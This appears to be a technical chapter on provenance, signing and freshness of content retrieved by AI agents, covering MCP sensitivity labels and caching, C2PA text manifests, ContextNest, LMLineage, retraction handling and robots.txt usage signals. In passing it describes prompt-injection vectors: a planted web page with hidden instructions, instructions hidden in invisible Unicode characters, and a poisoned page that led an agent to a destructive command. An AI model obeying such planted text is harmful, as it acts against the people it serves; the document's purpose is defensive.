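- `sensitiveHint` grades the data's sensitivity as low, medium or high.
- `privateHint` marks private data.
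- `openWorldHint` marks data from outside parties.
- `maliciousActivityHint` marks data in which the server has noticed signs of an attack.
- `attribution` records where the data came from.

Clients could attach labels to their requests too, so that a server would know how sensitive the incoming data is.

The labels are meant to persist as the agent works. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives three rules for combining a session's existing labels with those on a new result. Let *s* be the session's sensitivity, *b* any of the true-or-false labels and *A* the set of attributed sources. Then:

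- *s* becomes max(*s*, *s*_new), so sensitivity can rise but never fall.
- *b* becomes *b* OR *b*_new, so one true value is enough to make the session's label true.
- *A* becomes *A* ∪ *A*_new, so the list of sources only grows.

In the analyst's session, the labels would build up like this:

| After a result from | Sensitivity | Private | Open world | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed search | Low | No | No | Publisher |
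| Document store | High | Yes | No | Publisher, firm |
| Web search | High | Yes | Yes | Publisher, firm, search company |

By the third result, the host can detect that the context contains both private data and outside text, which are two parts of the trifecta. It could then restrict what the assistant sends by email. But the session keeps its high sensitivity even if the next email quotes only a public recall notice, because a label for the whole session can't show which parts of the context went into that email.

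Unlike the tool hints, most of these labels are warnings, and a host can act on a warning even from a server it doesn't trust. If an unknown server marks its own data as private, the host loses little by believing it. But a dishonest server can leave a warning out. It could also mark worthless data as highly sensitive, and because sensitivity never falls, that false label could hamper the rest of the session.

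SEP-1913 was still a draft in mid-July 2026, two weeks before the current revision of the protocol came out. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists it among the proposals before the Tool Annotations Interest Group, a forum that Morrow and Reichel lead. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification, and one of its open questions is whether tool results should have annotations at all. In the meantime, a firm that runs both the host and the server can define its own field under `_meta`, for instance to mark every complaint that arrived through the web form, though other people's hosts would ignore the field.

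### One label for many pages

Suppose the web search returns five items about the Orrin P3: the regulator's recall notice, a press release from the pump's maker, a news article that repeats the release, a nurse's forum post and the planted page. A single label for the whole result, such as "open-world content from the search company", can't help the assistant choose between the items because it applies to all five.

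A more specific label can do harm when it applies to a whole result. If the search company detects the hidden instructions in the planted page and sets `maliciousActivityHint` for the whole result, a host that discards flagged results also loses the recall notice. Similarly, the document store may return three test reports together with a complaint that names a nurse. Labeling the whole result private would stop the assistant from quoting the test reports, but leaving the label off would expose the nurse.

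SEP-1913 therefore allows a separate label on each item in a mixed result. This is a clear improvement, but the search company still usually doesn't know who wrote a page or whether the author copied it from somewhere else. It knows which address it fetched the page from and when, so the most it can honestly attest is that the text was at the regulator's address on a certain day. That is useful evidence only if the host trusts the search company to report it correctly.

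### From a hash to a verified signature

A server can write any label it likes, but only the holder of a private key can produce that key's signature. For the publisher's article on flow-rate errors, the process has four steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of the article. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is always 256 bits long. Written in hexadecimal, the hash of "hello world" begins b94d27b9 and that of "Hello World" begins a591a6d4.
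2. The software uses the publisher's private key to turn the hash into a signature, σ = Sign(private key, H(article)).
3. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for keys, has already checked who holds the matching public key. It issues a certificate, itself signed, that connects the key to the publisher's name.
4. The host computes the hash of the text it received and uses the public key to check it against the signature. It also checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts and that nobody has revoked it.

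If someone changed a word of the article on the way, the two hashes differ and the check fails.

The best-known open standard for signing media in this way comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It covers images, video, audio and documents. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the software that creates or edits a file records statements about it, called assertions. It then wraps them in a claim, which it signs on behalf of the person or organisation responsible. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest. When someone makes a file from other files, the new manifest can list them as ingredients, and a validator checks the integrity of each ingredient as well as the new file.

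The name in a certificate is only as reliable as the authority's checks. C2PA explains that for an ordinary website the authority checks control of the domain, while different uses of signed media will need different checks. C2PA (2025) describes a trust list and a second list for time-stamp authorities, which attest that a file existed at a given moment. A firm's host could use its own, much shorter list, containing for example the regulator, the publisher and the firm's engineers.

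### Signing plain text

A picture file has room for a manifest, but plain text consists only of its characters. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard offers three ways to attach a manifest to text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports all of them:

| Kind of text | Where the manifest goes |
|---|---|
| Web page | In the page's header, or at an address that the header links to |
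| Source code, Markdown and similar files | In a comment or opening block, as a link or as encoded data |
| Unstructured text | In invisible characters after the end of the visible text |

The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally tell software to display the preceding character in a particular form. Unicode has 256 of them, so the standard can assign one to each possible byte value. The manifest survives when someone copies and pastes the whole text, but this encoding nearly quadruples its size, so a manifest of 5,000 bytes takes up nearly 20,000.

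Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, object that this use of variation selectors violates binding rules in the Unicode standard. They concede that the design is unlikely to disrupt searching or display. They suspect the work was rushed because of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, and regulators might expect this even of a plain text file. The C2PA standard treats the method as a last resort, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another implementation. C2PA also allows publishers to keep manifests in a separate repository, which leaves the text unchanged.

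Storing a manifest in invisible characters causes particular problems for agents. Attackers can hide instructions in these characters, so a careful host removes them from tool results, but removing them before looking for a manifest destroys the signature. If the host leaves them in, the model receives thousands of meaningless characters. The host should therefore extract and check the manifest, then give the model only the clean text. The other two methods avoid this problem for web pages and Markdown files.

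### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on a document, like one on a tool manifest, proves which key signed the text and that the text is unaltered. If the certificate is sound and nobody has stolen the key, the host also knows the signer's name. The host could then detect the web page that imitates a regulator's notice, because the page's author can't sign with the regulator's key. It could also count reprints of the maker's press release as one source, provided the sites keep the signature intact.

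A signature doesn't show that the text is true, harmless or current. The pump's maker can validly sign a press release that wrongly calls the pump safe. A signer can include hidden instructions, or sign a page to which a stranger has added a comment. A safety notice from March keeps its valid signature after the regulator replaces it in June, and a time-stamp shows only that the notice existed in March.

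Credentials that identify running programs have similar limits. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that such a credential authenticates "the container and not the content". For example, a credential can verify the search company's server, but that server can still deliver a planted page.

Under C2PA, whoever consumes the content decides whether to trust it, based on the signer's identity and the information in the manifest. The standard was written for human readers, but an agent may read dozens of pages before anyone sees its answer, so someone has to turn that judgement into a rule beforehand. The firm might decide that only text signed with the regulator's key counts as a recall notice, and that the assistant reports anything else as an unconfirmed claim. Rejecting all unsigned text would be a mistake while few publishers sign theirs, because it would exclude sources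 such as the nurse's forum post.

### Versioned documents in ContextNest

An organisation has more control over its own documents than over the web, and can record their whole history. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an open format for doing this. Sulpovar works for PromptOwl, the company that maintains the software. Each document is a text file with its author, version and status at the top, and agents can read only published versions. In governed mode, nobody can publish their own work without another person's approval. The default mode has no such rule and approves new documents automatically.

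ContextNest uses linked hashes instead of signatures. The hash for version *n* of a document is

chain(*n*) = SHA-256(chain(*n* − 1) : content hash(*n*) : version number : editor : time of edit)

Each hash depends on the one before, so changing the editor's name on version 3 invalidates the stored hashes for version 3 and every later version. Each time someone publishes a document, the software also records a checkpoint listing the current version and hash of every published document. An auditor can use a checkpoint to rebuild what the collection contained on the day an agent answered a question.

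Sulpovar and colleagues claim that the chain detects tampering even by someone who can write to the stored files and their histories. That holds only if the intruder leaves the later hashes unchanged. SHA-256 uses no secret key, so an intruder with full access could change version 3, recompute all the later hashes and checkpoints, and leave a history that passes every check. To detect this, the organisation has to keep a recent checkpoint hash out of the intruder's reach or sign each checkpoint with a key stored elsewhere. The team planned to test how well the software detects tampering but had not yet done so.

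The team did test whether ContextNest keeps agents away from outdated documents. They wrote archived versions of six documents that contradicted the current ones, then asked 30 questions about the contradictions:

| How the model got its documents | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| ContextNest, selecting published documents by tag | 97% |
| Keyword search, archived versions included | 93% |
| Keyword search, published documents only | 90% |

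These percentages correspond to 29, 28 and 27 questions. Keyword search did slightly better with outdated documents included than with them excluded, so the test provides almost no evidence that filtering by version improved the answers. One failure clearly showed the danger of including outdated documents, when the model confidently described an error format that the organisation had abandoned. Another was unrelated to versions, because keyword search missed the right document. Selecting by tag used about a third as much text. In an earlier test of ten questions with no outdated documents, it had scored 80% against 90% for keyword search.

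A further experiment tested whether the same question always retrieves the same documents, which matters to anyone trying to reconstruct an agent's reasoning. The team ran 50 questions 20 times each on a collection of 1,060 documents. Tags and keyword search returned the same documents every time, while vector search returned varying sets for 40 of the questions. The team had rebuilt the vector index every five repetitions, with the documents in a new order, so an index left unchanged would vary less. An organisation can also log which version the agent read, as ContextNest does, instead of relying on repeatable retrieval.

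ContextNest can store a copy of what an outside server returns, along with its hash and the retrieval time. By default, it deletes the copy after 30 days. The copy helps the firm show what its assistant read at that time, even if the web page has since changed, but it isn't evidence of who wrote the page.

### When a server shortens or summarises signed text

Suppose the publisher signs its full article on flow-rate errors, and a search server returns a two-sentence excerpt along with the signature. The host computes the hash of the excerpt, which differs from the hash of the article, and the check fails. It would also fail if an attacker had rewritten the findings, so the host can't distinguish honest shortening from tampering. Even converting a web page to plain text can break a signature that covers the page.

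This is a serious obstacle for agents, because shortening text is much of what retrieval servers do. There are three main remedies:

| Remedy | What the host can verify | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Return the signed original | The whole article | The publisher |
| Sign each passage | That a passage belongs to the article | Whoever chose the passages |
| Chain of signed transformations | Who changed the text, and what they started from | The accuracy of every change |

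Returning the original gives the strongest assurance. The host can fetch the article, verify the signature, use a text search to confirm that the excerpt appears in it word for word, and then add only the excerpt to the model's context. The host needs access to the full article, which the publisher may sell separately. The check also works only for exact extracts, since a summary shares too few sentences with the original to match.

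A publisher can use a single signature to make each paragraph of an article verifiable without the rest. Its software can hash each paragraph, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and continue until one hash remains, which it signs. This structure is called a Merkle tree. For an article of 64 paragraphs, a server can return one paragraph with six other hashes, which add 192 bytes, and the host can use them to recompute the signed hash. ContextNest lets an agent request a single section of a document but stores a hash only for each whole version, so a recipient who has just the section can't verify it.

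Signed passages don't protect against selective quotation. If an article reports dangerous flow-rate errors in one paragraph and says in the next that they affected only one production batch, a server can return only the first paragraph and its signature will still verify. The host could also request the neighbouring paragraphs, but the limitation might be anywhere in the article.

A chain of signed transformations is the only method available for summaries. The search company would list the publisher's article as an ingredient in a new C2PA manifest, record that it had summarised the text, and sign the summary with its own key. The host could then confirm which article the company started from and that nobody had altered the summary afterwards. But a summary that reversed the article's meaning by leaving out the word "not" would still pass both checks. The chain would identify who was responsible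 for the error, which is useful in a dispute but little help to an agent that has to act immediately.

A provenance chain may also have missing links. In C2PA's example, someone crops a picture with a program that doesn't support the standard, and another person later edits and signs it. By signing, the second person implicitly vouches for the crop as well. A photo editor can check the crop before signing, but a gateway that signs thousands of results a minute can't examine each one, so its signature on a summary may mean only that the text passed through the gateway.

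The assistant should get the signed original of the recall notice, because the whole answer depends on it. A signed summary from a company the firm knows would usually be good enough for background reading about infusion pumps.

### Tracing an answer back to its sources

The assistant is an intermediary too. Its email to the analyst's colleague summarises pages from several servers, and no publisher's signature covers it. Asking the model for citations is the simplest way to show where each sentence came from, but the model generates citations like any other text, and they can be wrong.

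Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, developed a separate program that works out the sources without relying on the model's own account. The team, from a security laboratory at Lenovo, designed it to run alongside the agent without access to the model's internal workings. For each sentence of an answer, the program does the following:

1. It compares the meanings of individual words and finds the stretch of each input document that best matches the sentence.
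2. It computes a similarity score between the sentence and each of those stretches.
3. It attributes the sentence to the document with the highest score.
4. It uses the similarity as its confidence in that source and assigns the remainder to the model's own knowledge.

A sentence with a similarity of 0.72 to the user's request would therefore get 72% for the request and 28% for the model.

To test the method, the team labelled 71 sentences from answers to ten questions in Chinese, with help from a language model. They then had three other models answer the same questions and checked how often the program identified the right type of source: the user's request, the web or the model itself.

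| Model that wrote the answers | Correct source type |
|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 79% |
| qwen3.8-27b | 72% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 66% |

Accuracy was 55% to 63% in longer sessions, which the team assembled from the same questions. A simpler method that compared each sentence with every input sentence was right 41% to 57% of the time and took about 17 times as long. It named the web as the source too often, because a few of the thousands of sentences on a web page will resemble almost anything by chance.

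Even the higher figures are uncertain. The labels were for answers by a fourth model, Qwen3.6-35B, whose sentences would not have matched those of the three models in the table. The test also measured only the type of source. A typical case had one web page and one user request, so the results don't show how well the program would pick the right page out of five, which the analyst would need to know. The program's confidence figures are less reliable than its attributions. When it chose among the three types, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average.

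The program often wrongly attributed content to the user. In seven of ten replayed sessions, it lost track of the relevant web page because the answer looked more like the user's question. It would probably make the same mistake with the assistant's email, since almost every sentence would mention the Orrin P3 and its safety, as the analyst's request did.

In a demonstration, Hou and colleagues traced an agent's destructive command to the fragment of a poisoned web page that had caused it. Comparing the meaning of texts can reveal such a cause when the agent repeats or paraphrases the planted text. But if a page made the assistant copy a second recipient into an email, the email might contain no sentence similar to the planted text. MindGuard's attention scores could in principle reveal that kind of influence, but only to someone with access to the model's internals.

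## Keeping retrieved content current

The assistant could trace every sentence of its email to a genuine, correctly signed notice and still mislead the analyst's colleague, because the notice no longer applies. Checking for this takes more than looking at "the date", since a retrieved document has at least four. Suppose the regulator published a notice on 3 March telling hospitals to keep the Orrin P3's battery charged, and replaced it with a recall on 20 June. The assistant finds the March notice on 5 August:

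| Date | In the example | MCP field |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice applied | 3 March to 20 June | None |
| When the document last changed | 10 March, to correct a phone number | `lastModified`, which is optional |
| When the server indexed it | 12 June | None |
| When the host fetched it | 5 August | None, but the client can record the time itself |

A `lastModified` date of 10 March is accurate but doesn't help much, because many old notices still apply. The assistant needs to know about 20 June. Even the index date would help by showing that nobody had checked the page for almost two months. There is no standard field for either date, but a server can at least include them in the text it returns.

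### How long a client may reuse a copy

The July 2026 revision of MCP addresses the narrower problem of how long a client may reuse what it has already fetched. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* requires a server to send two hints, `ttlMs` and `cacheScope`, with the complete results of six operations: `server/discover`, `tools/list`, `prompts/list`, `resources/list`, `resources/templates/list` and `resources/read`.

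The list doesn't include `tools/call`, which handles all the assistant's searches, so search results arrive with no caching hint. The hints apply when the host reads a document by its URI, for instance by following a link in a search result.

`ttlMs` is a number of milliseconds, counted from the moment the client receives the reply. The reply is fresh while

now < t_received + ttlMs

A value of 3,600,000 means one hour. If the value is zero, negative or missing, the client should treat the reply as stale immediately. The server may change the document before the hour is up, so a copy that still counts as fresh can be out of date.

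A client must not use a cached reply for a request with a different method or parameters. It must not cache a reply that depended on extra answers it supplied during the request. It should check a copy's age when it next needs the document, rather than automatically fetching a new one each time a copy expires. It may fetch early if it suspects the document has changed. If the new fetch fails, perhaps because the server is down, the client may use the expired copy, and the specification sets no limit on how old that copy can be.

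A change notification overrides any time remaining on a cached copy. To receive notifications, a client must open a stream with `subscriptions/listen` and select the kinds of change it should be told about, according to Model Context Protocol's list of changes. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind both hints, notes that many clients and servers have trouble keeping such streams open and so need a method that works without them. Notifications can also leave outdated copies in the cache. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the Python development kit removes only the copy stored under the exact URI in the notification, so a notification about one section of a document leaves a cached copy of the whole document in place.

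McCaffrey considers the security risk of an excessively long `ttlMs` minimal, because clients can ignore the hint or fetch again if there are signs of a change. But there may be no such signs. If an intruder took over a server and sent out a false document with a `ttlMs` of a year, a client that followed the hint could keep using the document long after the owner had repaired the server. The Python and TypeScript kits limit this risk by keeping nothing for more than 24 hours, even if the server sets a longer `ttlMs`. If a fetch fails, the Python kit also reports the error instead of using an expired copy, which is the better choice for a safety notice.

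### Conflicting defaults for `cacheScope`

`cacheScope` determines who may reuse a copy. If it is `public`, a shared gateway may give the copy to any user. If it is `private`, a cache may reuse the copy only within the same authorization context, so a different access token needs a different cache. The sources disagree about what happens when nobody has set the field:

| Source | Default |
|---|---|
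| Proposal, comment in the schema | `public` |
| Proposal, section on compatibility | None, because no default is safe |
| Final specification | None, because servers must send the field |
| Python kit | `private`, both when sending and when reading |
| TypeScript kit (beta) and PHP kit | `private` when sending |
| C# kit | `public` when reading |
| mcpkit, a third-party kit for Go | `public` when reading |

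Some of these defaults are compatible. Model Context Protocol's TypeScript guide, *Cache responses*, and its PHP guide, *Caching*, describe what a server sends if its developer doesn't set a value. Model Context Protocol's *Interface ICacheableResult*, for C#, and mcpkit's *List TTL Migration* describe how a client should read a reply that lacks the field, and they contradict the Python kit on this. The C# kit also treats an unrecognised value as missing, so if a later revision added a scope stricter than `private`, an old C# client would read it as `public`.

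A missing scope often does no harm, because a reply that also lacks `ttlMs` counts as stale at once. When a reply has a positive `ttlMs` but no scope, `private` is clearly the better default. It leads to a few extra calls, but assuming `public` can expose one user's documents to another, which is an access-control failure.

### How a document becomes 26 hours old

Suppose a gateway stands between the analyst's host and a server that rebuilds its index every 24 hours. The server sends each document with a `ttlMs` of one hour and a `public` scope. The regulator issues its recall on a Monday at 09:01, a minute after the server copied the old notice.

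| Time | Event | Time since the server copied the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The server copies the notice | 0 |
| Tuesday 08:59 | The gateway fetches it from the server | 23 h 59 min |
| Tuesday 09:58 | The host fetches it from the gateway, with the same `ttlMs` | 24 h 58 min |
| Tuesday 10:57 | The assistant uses the host's copy | 25 h 57 min |

With every party obeying the caching hints, the maximum age of retrieved content is the index interval plus the time each cache may keep its copy. Here that is 24 + 1 + 1 = 26 hours, and a second gateway would add another hour.

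HTTP partly solves this problem with the `Age` header, which a web cache adds when it forwards a stored reply. The header gives the number of seconds since the original server produced or last confirmed the reply, and the recipient subtracts that from the permitted lifetime. MCP's `ttlMs` setting is modelled on HTTP's `max-age`, but MCP's caching rules have no equivalent of `Age`, and the permitted lifetime restarts each time a client receives the reply.

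A careful gateway could forward only the time remaining, which at 09:58 would be one minute. The host would then have to fetch again by 09:59, and the maximum would fall to 25 hours. The index accounts for 24 of those hours. An `Age` field wouldn't reveal them either, because the reply counts as new when the server sends it, even if the server's copy of the notice is old.

`ttlMs` also does not affect text already in the model's context. If the analyst reopens the conversation on Thursday, the old notice can still be in that context even if the host has deleted its cached copy.

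### Retracted papers

Withdrawal is harder to detect than an ordinary update. When a journal retracts a paper, usually for serious errors or misconduct, the paper often stays online unchanged, and the notice is a separate document. An agent that fetches the paper again may therefore get the same text.

MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* follows a breast cancer article that its journal retracted on 12 May 2025. The publisher's page had a red banner linking to the notice, and PubMed, the main index of medical papers, had a warning at the top of the article's record. The Retraction Watch database also collects such notices, and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, distributes it. OpenAlex, an open research catalogue, flags retracted papers too.

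A retraction notice can still fail to reach the agent. A repository may have copied the paper before it was retracted, or the program that extracts the text may skip the banner. A search server may not check a retraction database, and even if it does, MCP has no standard field for reporting the retraction.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of those he checked, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. In a separate random sample, OpenAlex had flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers, so a tool can usually detect a retraction by checking there. But journals had retracted all 397 at least two years earlier, so the result doesn't show how quickly OpenAlex flags new retractions.

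Models can't reliably identify retracted papers from training alone. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual public attention. The models identified only 12% to 18% as retracted, and their explanations were often wrong. With full texts, only 0.11% of their usable answers about sound papers wrongly claimed a retraction. In an earlier study by Thelwall's team, ChatGPT assessed the quality of 217 retracted or disputed papers 30 times each. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the retractions or disputes, although the researchers deliberately didn't ask about them.

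Tools that can search do better, though not reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked the free versions of nine tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none. This was a strict standard because it required explaining why the journal had retracted the paper. The first two questions, which asked for an overview and relevant articles, are closer to the analyst's request. On those questions, the number of retracted papers a tool included without a warning ranged from two of the 15 (Microsoft Copilot) to eight (SciSpace).

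Better retraction data can quickly improve a tool's results. In a 2025 test by MIT Technology Review, archived by the AI Incident Database, Consensus cited 18 retracted papers without a warning. After the company added retraction data from several sources, the tool cited five of the same papers. Ai2 ScholarQA cited 17 in that test, but it flagged the retraction when Tay tested it on a single well-publicised paper in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. Success with one famous retraction is evidently a poor guide to how a tool handles obscure ones.

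*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI systems that do research:

R = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning) / max(1, all citations that support a claim)

The score is easy to compute from Crossref and Retraction Watch data. But an answer with one retracted paper among 20 supporting citations scores 0.95, even if its conclusion depends entirely on that paper.

### Copies in an agent's memory

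Many agents save notes for later sessions. In May the assistant might have saved "the regulator has not recalled the Orrin P3" and used it to write a second note, "the P3 can stay on the shortlist". When the regulator recalls the P3 in June, a change notification can remove a cached web page, but both notes stay unchanged.

Searching the notes by relevance doesn't solve this, because an outdated note may remain highly relevant and the agent will keep retrieving it. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which notes depend on which, so that when one becomes invalid the software can invalidate the notes derived from it. The old notes stay available as history, which the firm would need if someone later asked why it had recommended the pump in May. The benchmark supplied the original links between notes, so the results don't show how well an agent would record those links itself.

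New information may also undermine a note without mentioning it. If the assistant reads in July that hospitals are returning their P3 pumps for a refund, it should doubt the note about the recall. *STALE* (2026) tests this kind of inference because earlier memory benchmarks mainly tested whether an agent could recover old information, and rarely whether it noticed that the information was out of date.

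### How well models handle outdated text

*HoH* (2025) reports that outdated text in the context reduced mainstream models' performance by at least 20%, even when the search had also found the current information.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measures how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer. It covers 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as a treatment that doctors once recommended and no longer do. When the model was not told to trust the document, a single outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. An instruction to follow the document raised the rates to 66% and 75%. In a stress test on GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, an outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

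For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, changing only the date on which they asked the question. The models' answers hardly changed. Once the prompt also stated when the document had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

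Gracia found something similar with 59 corrections to European Union laws. Five models shown the original and corrected passages side by side chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The labels made the answer nearly explicit, so neither experiment shows that models can work out which text applies without such help. Gracia's results also need confirmation, because he co-founded a company that sells related tools and an AI model made almost all the study's classifications.

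Ahmed and colleagues found that a search ranking that considered dates and signs of replacement reduced the harm by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. But Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* that earlier benchmarks made choosing the newest document look too effective, because nearly all their misleading documents were older than the correct one. Their own benchmark includes newer pages that answer a slightly different question, and old claims that an unreliable site has republished under a new date.

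Hu and colleagues also tested 13 models with web search on real questions about changing facts. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly. Experts had rewritten some of the questions until leading models consistently failed, so accuracy on ordinary questions is probably higher. To find the cause of the failures, the team gave the two best models only the documents that contained the answer, then added the other pages. The most common cause was conflicting information in those pages, rather than a search that missed the answer. The benchmark's own answers also went out of date, which accounted for 76% of its wrong annotations.

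### Three ways to check before acting

The host can fetch a document again just before using it, rely on an expiry date set by the publisher, or check for it in a revocation list, a published list of withdrawn items.

| Method | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching again | One call per document, and a delay | Changes since the server's last index, and notices published elsewhere |
| Validity date | Very little for the host, but the publisher has to set and renew the date | Withdrawal before the date |
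| Revocation list | One lookup per document, or one download for many | Documents without an identifier, and notices that haven't reached the list |

Validity dates give models the information that worked best in Ahmed and colleagues' tests. They suit advice with a planned end, but a regulator can't set its March notice to expire on the date of a recall it hasn't foreseen. It could instead make each notice valid for one day and renew it daily. A host that follows validity dates would then stop using a withdrawn notice within a day, but if the renewal system failed, every sound notice would expire too.

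Revocation lists work best for journal articles, which usually have a DOI, a permanent identifier that software can look up. A forum post has none, and an early draft of a retracted paper may have a different DOI from the published version. A paper's absence from a revocation list is only weak evidence that it is sound.

For the pump summary, the assistant should look up the DOI of every paper it cites and reread the regulator's own page before sending the email. The request for that page has to bypass every cache. The Python kit lets a program skip the host's cached copy, but a gateway could still return its own. The email should give the date of the checks, because the colleague may not open it until the following week.

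## How content owners state what AI systems may do

When the assistant rereads the regulator's page before sending the email, it makes one more automated visit to somebody else's website. The regulator won't mind, but a trade magazine that reviews infusion pumps might. It earns money from advertising and subscriptions, and the analyst may read the assistant's summary without ever opening the magazine. Since the magazine can't negotiate with every AI company, it can publish signals that tell automated visitors which uses it accepts. (Servers that sell licensed content can set their terms by contract instead.)

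### Robots.txt

The oldest of these signals is a text file called robots.txt at the top level of a website. Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022. The magazine's file might read:

```
User-Agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-Agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
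```

The first group of rules is a request that GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, stay off the whole site. The second group lets every other crawler fetch anything except the subscribers' pages. A crawler looks for the group that names it, then follows the rule in that group with the longest matching path.

Robots.txt rules apply to crawlers, which the RFC defines broadly as automatic clients, and they cover only fetching. If a company uses one crawler for both search and training, a publisher can't allow search while refusing training. Under the RFC, the rules are also not a form of access authorization, and any program can ignore them.

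### The IETF's AI Preferences drafts

An IETF working group, AI Preferences, is writing two documents that would let owners state what others may do with a page after fetching it. Neither is finished:

| Draft | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (what an owner can say) | 08, September 2026 | Active, with a notice that it does not reflect the group's consensus |
| Attachment (where to say it) | 05, 19 August 2026 | Active again after version 04 expired |

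Lumar, which sells website-analysis software, reports that nobody has deployed either draft beyond the authors' demonstrations. Neither draft has reached the committee that approves IETF standards. The IETF group's public record, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, shows that the group had moved its target from August 2025 to August 2026. It missed the second date too.

Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three categories of use:

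| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `train-ai` | Changing the learned parameters of a generative AI model |
| `ai-use` | Giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user provided it directly |
| `search` | Selecting pages and sending users to them, with a link and short excerpts but no generated summaries |

An owner can answer `y` or `n` to each category. If the owner doesn't answer, the preference is unknown, and the draft sets no default. When two statements conflict, the refusal applies, although a licence can override it. Permission for search also overrides a refusal in the other categories, so a search engine may train a ranking model on pages that allow search but are marked `train-ai=n`, if it uses the model only for search.

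Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, provide two places for these answers. One is a new rule in robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=n, ai-use=y
```

Besides using robots.txt, a site can state its preferences in a header that it sends with the page, such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n`. The header applies to that copy of the page. A preference in robots.txt applies to pages a crawler fetches while that version of the file is current, so a magazine that later changes its mind can't apply new terms to copies a crawler already has.

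Under the robots.txt rule, paths that crawlers may not fetch have no usage preferences, which leaves a gap for agents. Suppose the magazine disallows its whole site, but an agent fetches a review anyway because its developer doesn't consider it a crawler. The agent would find no `ai-use` preference for the review in robots.txt. To express one, the magazine would have to send the header as well.

### What the working group disagreed about

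The hardest question has been whether owners should be able to refuse the use of their pages as input to a model. Open Future (2026), where Keller works, describes two positions taken in 2025 on a broad category for such use as irreconcilable. The editors kept the category in the draft. At an October 2025 meeting in Zürich, the group tried to define categories by what an AI system produces, according to Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025). That approach later failed too. IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated account of a March meeting, reports that a formal call for final comments had not produced consensus and that the group had reduced its aims to a minimum. Version 07 of the vocabulary, from Keller and Thomson in August, contained only training and search. Less than a month later, version 08 restored the missing category as `ai-use`.

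In IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), supporters of the category argued that crawling for AI answers is replacing search traffic, so small publishers lose visitors, and that garbled answers can damage a publisher's reputation. One participant objected that controlling how people use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The objection has some force, because a reader of the magazine has always been free to summarise a review for a colleague. But the magazine could afford to publish openly partly because visits to its site brought in income, which it loses when an agent reads for its readers.

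In April, participants strongly preferred a definition of training that covered AI models in general, partly because a company could train a model for some other purpose and later use it to generate text. Version 08 nevertheless covers only generative models, and it excludes training for exclusively non-generative tasks even if the model could generate text. The group also struggled with search. IETF (2026) records a concern at the March meeting that sites refusing AI training would disappear from search results, and the observation that essentially all search now uses AI somewhere.

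One participant wanted the draft to state that a website's terms of use prevail over a conflicting preference. Others replied that terms a site writes unilaterally differ from a negotiated contract, and that the IETF has no mandate to rank legal documents. The current draft says only that preferences do not affect applicable law.

### Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing

Two other groups didn't wait for the IETF. In September 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for millions of websites, introduced Content Signals, an extra line in robots.txt:

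```
User-Agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

A third signal, `ai-input`, covers using a page to answer a question in real time, which is what the analyst's assistant does. Like the IETF vocabulary, Content Signals applies to anyone who fetches the site automatically, and a missing signal neither grants nor refuses permission. Cloudflare said it would add the line shown above to the files it manages for more than 3.8 million domains. It left out `ai-input` because it didn't want to guess what the owners preferred. The signal most relevant to agents was therefore missing from most of these sites unless the owner added it.

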